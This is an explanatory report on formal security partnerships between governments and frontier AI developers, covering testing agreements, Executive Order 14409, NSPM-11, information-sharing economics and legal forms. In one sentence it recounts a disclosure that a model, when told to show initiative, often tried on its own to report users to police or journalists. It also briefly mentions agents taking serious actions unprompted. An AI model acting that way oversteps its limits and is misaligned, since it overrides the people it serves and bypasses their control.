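# Formal cooperation between governments and AI companies on security: sharing information, protecting business interests and serving national security

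## What formal cooperation between governments and AI companies is

Governments and AI companies cooperate formally on security when they agree in writing to keep exchanging things each needs from the other, such as access to AI models, warnings about attackers and technical help. Most of this cooperation is American because most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are American. It is also new. The US government signed its first testing agreements with these developers in August 2024, and less than two years later a presidential order had brought the Treasury, the signals intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency into the work.

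Governments and AI companies both have a practical reason to share information. A company whose model serves millions of people sees attempts at misuse that no police force or intelligence service would see, but it rarely knows who is behind them. An intelligence service may well know, but it cannot simply read the company's records, and it learns what a new model can do only when someone lets it try the model.

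### The parties and what each holds

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hold the models, including some that nobody outside the company has used yet. They keep records of what customers ask for, and they employ many of the people who best understand how the models behave. A developer can close an abusive account but cannot arrest its owner, and it usually cannot tell an ordinary criminal from a foreign intelligence officer who uses the same tools. Developers are also targets, since a rival state would gain a great deal by stealing a model.

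Models need enormous computing power, so cooperation can also involve cloud providers and chip makers. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the machines in their data centres. They know who is renting large amounts of computing power, and they control the buildings that house many of the models. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, know who has bought the specialised processors and what can go wrong in the hardware. Neither ordinarily knows much about what a customer's model is doing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to the military and intelligence agencies, defines AI security to cover this whole chain, from chips and servers through cloud services to finished applications. A company can belong to more than one category. Google trains models, rents out computing power and designs its own chips, so an agreement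 with Google may involve three sets of secrets.

Civilian testing bodies examine models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyber-attack or a chemical weapon. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI can see across competing companies, which no single company can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But it cannot order a company to hand over a model, and it does not collect intelligence. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it the lead on unclassified evaluations. For secret matters it relies on national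 security specialists from elsewhere in government, whom it brings together in the TRAINS Taskforce. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Both bodies began as "safety" institutes and changed their names in 2025. Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The American body has since changed its name again. Under a September 2026 order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NIST's web page for the body is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, or CAISSI. Apart from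 the new vocabulary, the tasks listed there are almost word for word the same as in 2025. The agreements of May 2026 use the older name, CAISI.

Intelligence and defence agencies hold much of what the companies lack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, knows a good deal about which foreign groups are breaking into what. Weapons specialists in government can judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is correct, which few software engineers could do. The White House memorandum lists what such agencies may offer to willing companies:

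- threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how, and with what signs;
- joint exercises in which experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies cannot do alone;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence manufacturers already get.

The same document shows that the agencies have shortages of their own. It orders them to buy models faster, to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their staff. It also orders the creation of a reserve of AI specialists from outside government whom agencies could call on when needed.

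### What makes a partnership formal

A formal partnership is standing cooperation with named parties, written terms and a continuing channel. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI fit this definition closely. The terms provide for testing before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, joint research, and work in classified environments. The channel runs through CAISI, which NIST describes as industry's primary point of contact within the government, and through the taskforce, where officials from other agencies regularly give feedback. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match new instructions from the administration, so those partnerships had already continued beyond their original terms.

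Written terms do not have to be enforceable or public. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements the two companies signed in 2024 were memoranda of understanding without legal force. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details of the government's voluntary testing framework of August 2026. Such terms are still worth writing down because they record what each side has promised and let a new official or head of security pick up where the last one stopped.

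Governments and AI companies often cooperate informally. A developer that discovers a break-in can phone an official it knows, which may be the quickest way to get help. But the call doesn't settle who else in government will hear about the break-in, whether a regulator could later use the information against the company, or whether anyone will answer next time.

A regulation binds every company of a certain kind, whether or not the company agrees, and usually carries a penalty. A voluntary partnership binds only those who join it, and they can normally leave. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), the June 2026 order behind the testing framework, takes the voluntary approach and rules out any reading of its frontier-model section as a mandatory licensing scheme. The distinction may be less clear in practice. *Trump's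 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that voluntary arrangements of this sort could become something that companies feel obliged to follow.

An ordinary purchase also differs from formal cooperation. When an agency buys the use of a model, the contract sets the price and what the supplier must deliver. Without special clauses, it does not oblige the supplier to report what it sees in the rest of its business, or the agency to pass on a warning. Governments can also treat purchasing and cooperation separately. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it lists testing arrangements and the sharing of threat intelligence among the possible grounds for a temporary exception.

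### Weights, safeguards, classification and clearance

Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or protections. Most customers use the leading commercial models without having access to the weights, by sending requests to the developer's or a cloud provider's computers.

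Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters to catch those the model doesn't refuse. A reduced-safeguard model is a version with those protections weakened or removed, so that evaluators can measure abilities that refusals would hide. Developers often supply such versions to CAISI. A stolen one would be more useful to a criminal than the version sold to the public.

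Classification is a government's system for labelling information by how much its disclosure would harm national security. The American levels are confidential, secret and top secret, and passing classified material to someone without permission to see it can be a crime. Partnerships have to deal with classification early, because the NSA's process for deciding which models fall under the June order is classified.

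A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level. The person must also need the particular information for their work. Investigations can take months, and the United States grants clearances only to citizens, with few exceptions. At a developer with international staff, the engineer best able to fix a problem may therefore not be allowed to know the details.

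### Three interests in tension

Any such partnership has to serve three conflicting interests. The first is sharing enough information to detect threats. An attack may leave one trace in a developer's records, another at a cloud provider and a third in an intelligence report, and these may not look alarming until someone puts them together. This favours sharing information early and widely, before anyone is sure what it means.

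A company's interest in protecting its business gives it reason to limit what it shares. Shared information could help a rival, upset a customer or come out in a lawsuit, and an unreleased model is among the most valuable things a company owns. Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine what the June order would mean for their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part. The order makes the government's early access to models subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, and to safeguards against untrustworthy insiders.

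Security can also mean the security of one particular state. Intelligence agencies and testing bodies work for their own countries. CAISI's tasks include guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome, and the White House memorandum refers to securing a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries. But a developer sells to banks, hospitals and ministries in many countries, and these customers may reasonably ask whom it is working for.

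Sharing information, protecting business interests and serving national security can conflict in a developer's ordinary work. Suppose a developer's security staff notice an account using a model to probe the login pages of a water company in Ohio. The account belongs to a software firm in Brazil, which resells access to several hundred clients. The user could be a criminal, a foreign spy, or a consultant whom the water company hired to test its defences. A US agency might recognise the pattern within minutes. But to ask, the developer has to hand over records that contain the requests of the Brazilian firm's innocent clients and reveal how the developer detects misuse. If the Brazilian firm finds out, it may switch to a competitor.

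Now suppose that the agency recognises the attacker, cannot say how it did so, and asks the developer to leave the account open so that it can watch. This might help American intelligence, but it also leaves the water company exposed for longer and involves the developer in secret surveillance of a foreign customer. Nobody has behaved unreasonably, but without terms agreed beforehand, a few tired people have to decide on the spot what the developer must hand over and whether it may refuse the agency's request.

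In June 2026 the US government placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which are legal restrictions on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The controls effectively took both models off the market, Forlini reported, and the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again.

### Timeline

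- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the "first-of-their-kind" according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
- February and June 2025: Britain renames its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renames its own CAISI.
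- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 and 5 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, then the national security memorandum NSPM-11.
- August 2026: The White House completes its framework for testing frontier models, still unpublished a month later when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.
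- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose subtitle, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) gives it, is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".
- 3 December 2026: The White House announces milestones for the signatories, with deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

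## Deciding whether a formal partnership is worth its costs

Officials and developers can already talk informally, and governments can already buy models, demand records and pass laws. A formal partnership is worth having only if it brings out useful information that these routes would miss, and if that information justifies the staff time, delay and risk involved.

### The case for a standing channel

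The argument that advocates make has three premises:

1. Developers and the state each know things about AI threats that the other needs and cannot easily learn alone.
2. A serious incident leaves too little time to build a secure channel between them.
3. Warnings benefit many people who do not pay for them, so companies left to themselves supply too few.

If all of this is true, governments and developers should set up the channel for sharing security information before they need it, and should not assume that participants will share information out of goodwill.

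There is good evidence that governments and AI companies each have knowledge the other lacks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, calls AI risk "a public problem in private hands". In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, staff and know-how. But they also think companies are badly placed to study what a hostile state could do with AI. That would mean training or altering models with the state's aims and data in mind, which is unlikely to make money and requires intelligence that companies don't have. Assessing nuclear risk, for example, needs both sides. Since early 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, has helped Anthropic assess whether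 its models contain dangerous information about nuclear weapons.

The argument about time comes mainly from *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026). Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Cleared staff, secure computers and agreements on access all take time to arrange. She worries most about biological misuse, which is rare. The evidence is often highly secret, and companies and government have no established way to exchange it, whereas defenders already have unclassified ways to discuss cyber-attacks, which are common. However, the suspension supports a narrower conclusion than she draws, because Anthropic had signed a testing agreement with the government in 2024. Having a channel was not enough, and the terms also have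 to cover what happens when the two sides disagree about a danger.

Companies have several reasons to keep warnings to themselves. Disclosing a problem can make a company look more dangerous than competitors that say nothing. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4, when told to show initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to the police or journalists. Egan and colleagues recount that the company drew criticism, although later tests found similar behaviour in several competing models. They also mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Hersman points out that, under export controls, merely passing on certain weapons-related findings can expose a company to prosecution.

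Even so, companies volunteer some serious warnings. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptography, promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). But the discovery reflected well on both companies and concerned their own security. Both brought forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reported. Companies are more likely to hold back a warning that is embarrassing, uncertain or mainly useful to others.

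### What economic models predict

Economists studied this problem two decades ago, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies warn each other about cyber-attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm chooses its spending, x, to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

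P(x, y) × L + x

L is the loss from a breach, and P is the probability of one. The help a firm gets from its partner, y, is the partner's spending multiplied by the fraction of its security knowledge that the partner shares. Each firm keeps spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of security work shared by a partner protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose that two firms would each spend $10 million alone, and that each shares a quarter of what it learns with the other. Each will then spend only $8 million, because a quarter of its partner's $8 million supplies the other $2 million. Both firms save money, but neither is any safer.

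Under other assumptions, sharing information can make security better or worse. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because the savings outweigh the added risk. A government that wants to reduce breaches, and not just make security cheaper, therefore cannot assume that sharing will do so.

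Gordon and colleagues prove that two firms both gain from sharing security information if somebody can enforce the sharing at no cost. If the firms are free to choose, however, they share nothing, even though the model leaves out leaks and commercial rivalry. When one firm shares more, its partner spends less on security and so has less information to share in return. Each firm therefore does better by withholding its information and hoping that the other shares. Both also spend too little on security, because neither counts the benefit to its partner.

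One remedy in the paper is to charge each firm for its partner's actual losses and pay it a fixed rebate. A firm that withheld information would then pay for all the losses this caused its partner. But the organisation running the scheme would have to know how every firm's spending affects its risk, and no AI testing body knows this. The evidence on whether firms share information was thin but discouraging. In a 2002 survey that the paper cites, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an industry centre.

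*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by adding customers' reactions to the model. Two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A leak drives customers away, but customers trust a firm more when they know it learns from its rival. If this gain in trust is large enough, sharing and investment become complements, so when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Larger firms gain more from sharing, and so do firms in more competitive markets, partly because sharing reduces the pressure to cut prices.

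Two changes to the assumptions undo this result. If a rival's sharing puts customers off instead of reassuring them, neither firm shares anything. If security costs grow with sales, shared information lowers the rival's cost per customer and helps it undercut the firm that shared. When that effect is strong, a firm shares less when its rival shares more, and firms free-ride again. Even in the favourable case, firms share less than would be best for society. An industry body that coordinated them would do better, though Gal-Or and Ghose warn that members might also use it to fix prices.

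Both models concern companies sharing information with each other, whereas a government agency doesn't compete with a developer for customers. But it still matters whether the information replaces the developer's own security work or complements it. A developer that receives a finished list of hostile accounts from an agency may decide it needs fewer investigators, while a description of a new method of attack makes its investigators more useful because they know what to look for. An agency that wants to strengthen a company's own defences should prefer to share information that complements the company's work, where secrecy allows.

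AI developers seem fairly likely to meet the conditions for free-riding. They screen enormous numbers of requests, so part of their security cost grows with sales. Customers may well reward a developer for exposing foreign hackers, but the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure suggests they may not do so when it exposes faults in its own model. A partnership will therefore probably receive plenty of information about attackers but have more difficulty getting information about the AI models. This is a prediction from theory, since neither paper tested its theory on real sharing arrangements.

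### One report, priced for the company and for society

In a hypothetical example, a developer finds signs of a planned cyber-attack. Reporting them to the government has a 10% chance of averting $500 million of damage, so the expected benefit to society is $50 million. The developer would capture only 5% of that benefit, or $2.5 million, because most of the potential victims have no connection to it.

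The developer also estimates a 2% risk that the report will leak and cost it $300 million in lost customers and lawsuits, an expected loss of $6 million. Paying lawyers and engineers to prepare the report would cost another $1 million. The developer would bear $7 million in expected costs for a benefit of $2.5 million, so it doesn't report, even though reporting would have left society $43 million better off after subtracting the developer's costs.

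If better handling cuts the leak risk to 0.2%, the expected cost falls to $1.6 million and the developer shares. It would do so at any leak risk below 0.5%. At the original risk, offering to pay for the paperwork would not have changed the decision, because the expected loss from a leak alone was more than the developer stood to gain.

| Illustrative case | Expected benefit to society | Benefit to the developer | Cost to the developer | Developer's choice |
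|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning, 2% leak risk | $50m | $2.5m | $7m | Withhold |
| Strong warning, 0.2% leak risk | $50m | $2.5m | $1.6m | Share |
| Faint warning, 0.2% leak risk | $5m | $0.25m | $1.6m | Withhold |

The faint warning has only a 1% chance of averting the damage. It is still worth more to society than it costs, but the developer would not send it even through a leak-proof channel, because preparing the report costs four times what the developer would gain. Faint warnings matter because several together can reveal an attack. To get such reports, a government has to make them very cheap to send, pay for them or require them.

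### Costs to price before joining

A developer should estimate at least these costs:

- Scarce staff and computing power. Security testing competes with the developer's own projects for both. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that some companies might create a separate subsidiary for secret work, but this would be expensive and harder to manage.
- Delay. Under the June 2026 executive order the government can have up to 30 days with a covered frontier model, one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, before trusted partners receive it. General release usually comes later still, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's briefing.
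- Legal exposure. Besides export controls, the developer has to consider competition law if rivals take part in the same exchange.
- Pressure on its research. The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography work after they reported the weaknesses. The companies appear to have continued, and argued that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, Khaleej Times reported.
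- The goodwill of its staff. Leading researchers come from many countries, and Zelikow and colleagues think enough of them must believe that the work makes more than one country safer.

A government has a different list:

- Money and expertise. Egan and colleagues put CAISI's 2025 funding at $10–20 million and recommend $59.2 million a year. The best-paid job in the relevant part of its parent agency's 2025 budget request came with $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.
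- Risk to intelligence sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal how an agency obtained it.
- An uneven picture. In November 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the government early access, but the latest technical summaries from Google and xAI did not mention sharing information with it. Google DeepMind and xAI have since signed agreements, but members may still share unequally.
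- Unfair advantage. Official support for a few chosen companies can help them against competitors that did not get it.
- Mistrust. CSET warns that too much secrecy about what AI can do may lead other countries to misread American intentions.

### Capture, creeping compulsion and the case for law

A government that learns about danger mainly from the companies it is supposed to oversee may come to share their view of it. Its officials may also hope to work for those companies later. Zelikow and colleagues, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, favour a partnership but accept that a state relying on private AI gains an interest in the companies' profits. They propose keeping the body that evaluates threats separate from the regulators and giving it enough expertise to check companies' tests for itself. They would also stop favoured companies from using government support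 against competitors, perhaps by limiting which other businesses the favoured companies can enter.

Hersman wants firewalls that prevent agencies from using shared information to punish the company that supplied it. These would make reporting safer for companies, but could leave a regulator unaware of a danger that other government officials already know about. The evaluating body therefore needs a short list, agreed in advance, of findings it will always pass to regulators. Companies may report a little less as a result, but that is probably worth accepting where lives are at risk.

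Some critics expect voluntary review to become licensing. The June order expressly rules this out, but the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, already calls the framework a de facto licensing regime. An analysis in Just Security, a national security law journal, points out that the order creates a government test for deciding when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory system would need most. Its author counts this as a strength. *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as going beyond any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. *New AI Executive Order*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, predicts that a major AI-enabled breach would revive the debate over compulsory review. Fenwick adds that many developers would find it harder to refuse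 because the government is an important customer.

These critics may well be right about where policy is going, but that does not mean a company should stay out. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models under powers that do not depend on any partnership, and a company that refuses to take part is still subject to those powers. By joining, it can at least influence how the tests work. To find out whether a scheme is voluntary, a company can ask before signing whether it could decline a review and keep its government contracts.

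Others object that partnerships are a poor replacement for binding law. A law covers companies that would rather stay silent, and it removes the disadvantage of being the only one to disclose. The model by Gordon and colleagues supports this view, because in it everyone gains from enforced sharing but nobody shares without enforcement. California enacted such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services and protect whistleblowers.

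The usual reply is that law is slow and can do damage. American rules typically take two to three years to complete. Egan and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days the White House took to produce its 2025 AI plan. They also cite Europe as a warning, since its share of notable AI models fell from almost a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. Europe's decline is weak evidence against a reporting law, because the European Union adopted its AI Act only in 2024, and Egan and colleagues themselves say that regulation alone does not determine competitiveness. They also describe an opposite case, in which early leaders of American aviation asked for federal safety rules because passengers did not trust aeroplanes.

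A better reason for caution is that regulators can enforce a legal duty only if they can check compliance. The result from Gordon and colleagues depends on the assumption that enforcement costs nothing. An inspector can find out whether a company reported a break-in, because break-ins leave records, but can hardly prove that an engineer kept a suspicion to herself. A company's duty to report also does not oblige an intelligence agency to tell the company anything.

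Egan and colleagues take a position between the two. They would keep sharing voluntary for now, but have officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary approach fails. Such a plan needs a sound legal basis. Zelikow and colleagues relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Its authorisation lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when Egan and colleagues wrote that November.

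### When to choose a partnership, a law or neither

A partnership is the better choice when the information needs explaining and each side holds part of it, as in judging whether a model's advice about a virus is dangerous. There should be few enough companies that the people involved can know each other, and the benefits of sharing should outweigh the risk of leaks. The agency must also have staff who can act on a report and send something useful back.

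A law requiring companies to report information is better than a partnership when officials can define the information exactly and verify that they received it, and when one company's failure to report could defeat the purpose. Thefts of model weights and incidents that injure people meet these conditions. A law can also cover weak warning signs if it defines them by something observable, such as every account that a developer closes for suspected hacking. Governments can use both, with the law requiring the basic facts and the partners discussing what they mean.

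A formal partnership is sometimes not worth its costs. Sharing reports with an agency that lacks the staff to read them creates a risk of leaks and no benefit. A small developer whose models add little to what anyone can already download may spend more on lawyers than its warnings are worth. Some information should be public, and CSET includes here the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. Where an existing channel already works, as the ordinary reporting of software flaws often does, a new one mostly adds another place where secrets can leak.

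## Choosing the institution and its legal form

A government and a developer that decide to cooperate must choose an institution to host the partnership and a legal form to hold each side to its commitments. The host largely determines who else in government hears about a dangerous model, and the legal form affects how much of the partnership survives a change of president, minister or chief executive. There are six main options, and the United States already uses several at once.

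| Form | Usual host | What binds the parties | Who can end it | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and testing agreement | A civilian testing body, such as CAISI or UK AISI | Signed terms, often without legal force | Either side | Make a developer hand over a model |
| Executive-order framework | Agencies that the president names | The order binds agencies, while developers join by choice | The president, or any developer for itself | Create compulsory licensing without authority from a law |
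| Intelligence-agency partnership | An agency such as the NSA | Separate agreements and secrecy rules | Either side, though duties of secrecy continue | Let the public check its work |
| Industry association or sharing centre | The member companies | Membership rules | The members | Bind outsiders, or release government secrets |
| Certification consortium | An industry body that relies on outside auditors | The conditions of the certificate | The members, or any company for itself | Fine a company or force it to join |
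| Statute | An agency that the legislature names | Law, with penalties | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Adapt quickly |

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four governance models. They first studied seven existing security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that a successful regime needs a capable lead body, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Fewer companies complied where one of these was weak.

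In the first of four models, Congress makes security standards compulsory, and a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects developers, penalises them and can suspend their operations. In the second, developers must meet security standards before federal agencies can use their models. In the third, an industry consortium certifies companies that pass outside audits. The fourth is voluntary collaboration on particular problems, such as setting standards, sharing intelligence and vetting staff.

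Mitch and colleagues rate compulsory standards high for security and likely compliance, but expect them to burden companies most. They place federal authorisation in the middle on all three. They expect certification and voluntary collaboration to burden companies little, but rate certification medium-low for security and compliance, and collaboration low for both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern how well developers protect their own systems, so a partnership that mainly exchanges warnings may be worth more than its low rating suggests.

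### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

A testing agreement is quick to set up because it needs no new law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, favours this approach for CAISI. Developers could show CAISI significantly more capable models a few weeks before release, and the government could respond to any threat through channels it already has. The institute fears that a regulator with the power to block releases would become a political tool for later administrations.

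But a testing agreement depends on the stability of the agency that hosts it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress. An administration can therefore reorganise it without asking lawmakers. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

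Britain uses the same legal form but has spent far more on the institution. UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, and the British government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is voluntary and not legally binding. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, nevertheless describes the British institute as far more powerful than the American one, which he calls a bit player. Its influence comes from money and expertise, which make its tests worth having, but a later government could cut both.

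### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the White House order of June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to build a process for the most capable models. It has four parts:

1. **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop secret tests of what AI models can do in cyber-attacks, and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
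2. **Designation.** The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. **A voluntary framework.** A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access and help to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next.
4. **A limit.** Clause 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

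Ropes & Gray observed that putting the NSA in charge of evaluating commercial AI was a significant choice. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a role in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult on designation. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test such a model under a separate agreement.

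The order binds officials and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government. It requires agencies to protect a developer's secrets, but a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under a contract or a separate law. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Clause 3(c) partly restates existing law. Trump could not have imposed compulsory licensing without statutory authority, and according to an analysis in Just Security, courts would have stopped any such attempt at once. But the government has other ways to press a developer, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts how it used them. The export controls on Anthropic's models came on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6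 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The company launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what the news site Axios described as a green light.

Few companies would want to risk refusing two weeks after a competitor had to withdraw two products, though these events don't prove that OpenAI had no choice.

### How the parties bargained over the terms

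The White House first planned to sign the order on 21 May 2026, and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China.

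The draft requested access up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to up to 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. This is a large concession to developers. Ninety days is longer than a product cycle, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubted that CAISI could keep up with a 90-day queue, since developers had recently released six models in three months. The shorter period probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it leaves less time for testing.

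The bargaining had less effect on who decides. The leaked draft already gave the NSA the lead on the benchmark and contained the clause against licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported it despite its drawbacks, because the alternative was government access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. But they also thought that a few phone calls could stop an order, and that only Congress could provide stable rules.

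Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework in the summer, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the finished version to these companies and several others, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they show state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A mix of administration officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

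The White House did not plan to publish the framework, even though the order does not classify it. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress.

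On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). No publication had been reported by early December. But the government had to list the withheld records, and the list shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners may have a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing early users five weeks before they finished the written rules. When asked for the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order, which it also withheld.

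### The intelligence partnerships in NSPM-11

The executive order mainly addresses the harm a powerful model could do. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June memorandum known as NSPM-11, also addresses threats to the models themselves. Section 4(c) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships are meant to protect the most advanced American AI, including from malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

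The clause does not require agencies to offer any particular kind of help, or specify what a company should give in return. Agencies need only coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable", so a developer could have to negotiate with several at once. The developer should ask for one named contact and written terms from each agency that wants its information.

The deadline fell on 3 October 2026. The clause does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, and any that involve secret intelligence may not be made public. On 16 October the NSA's AI centre, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten practices for handling AI agents that take serious actions without being told to, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said they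 had worked with the companies involved to assess new weaknesses in cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Both could have happened without the memorandum, so they are not evidence that the agencies met its deadline.

### Industry bodies and certification

Companies can also run the cooperation themselves through an industry association. Leading AI developers exchange safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum, which can pass a warning between members without waiting for a government official. It works much like sharing centres in other industries. Members write the association's rules and can leave it. An association has no authority over companies that never joined, and it can circulate classified intelligence only if an agency agrees and the recipients have clearances.

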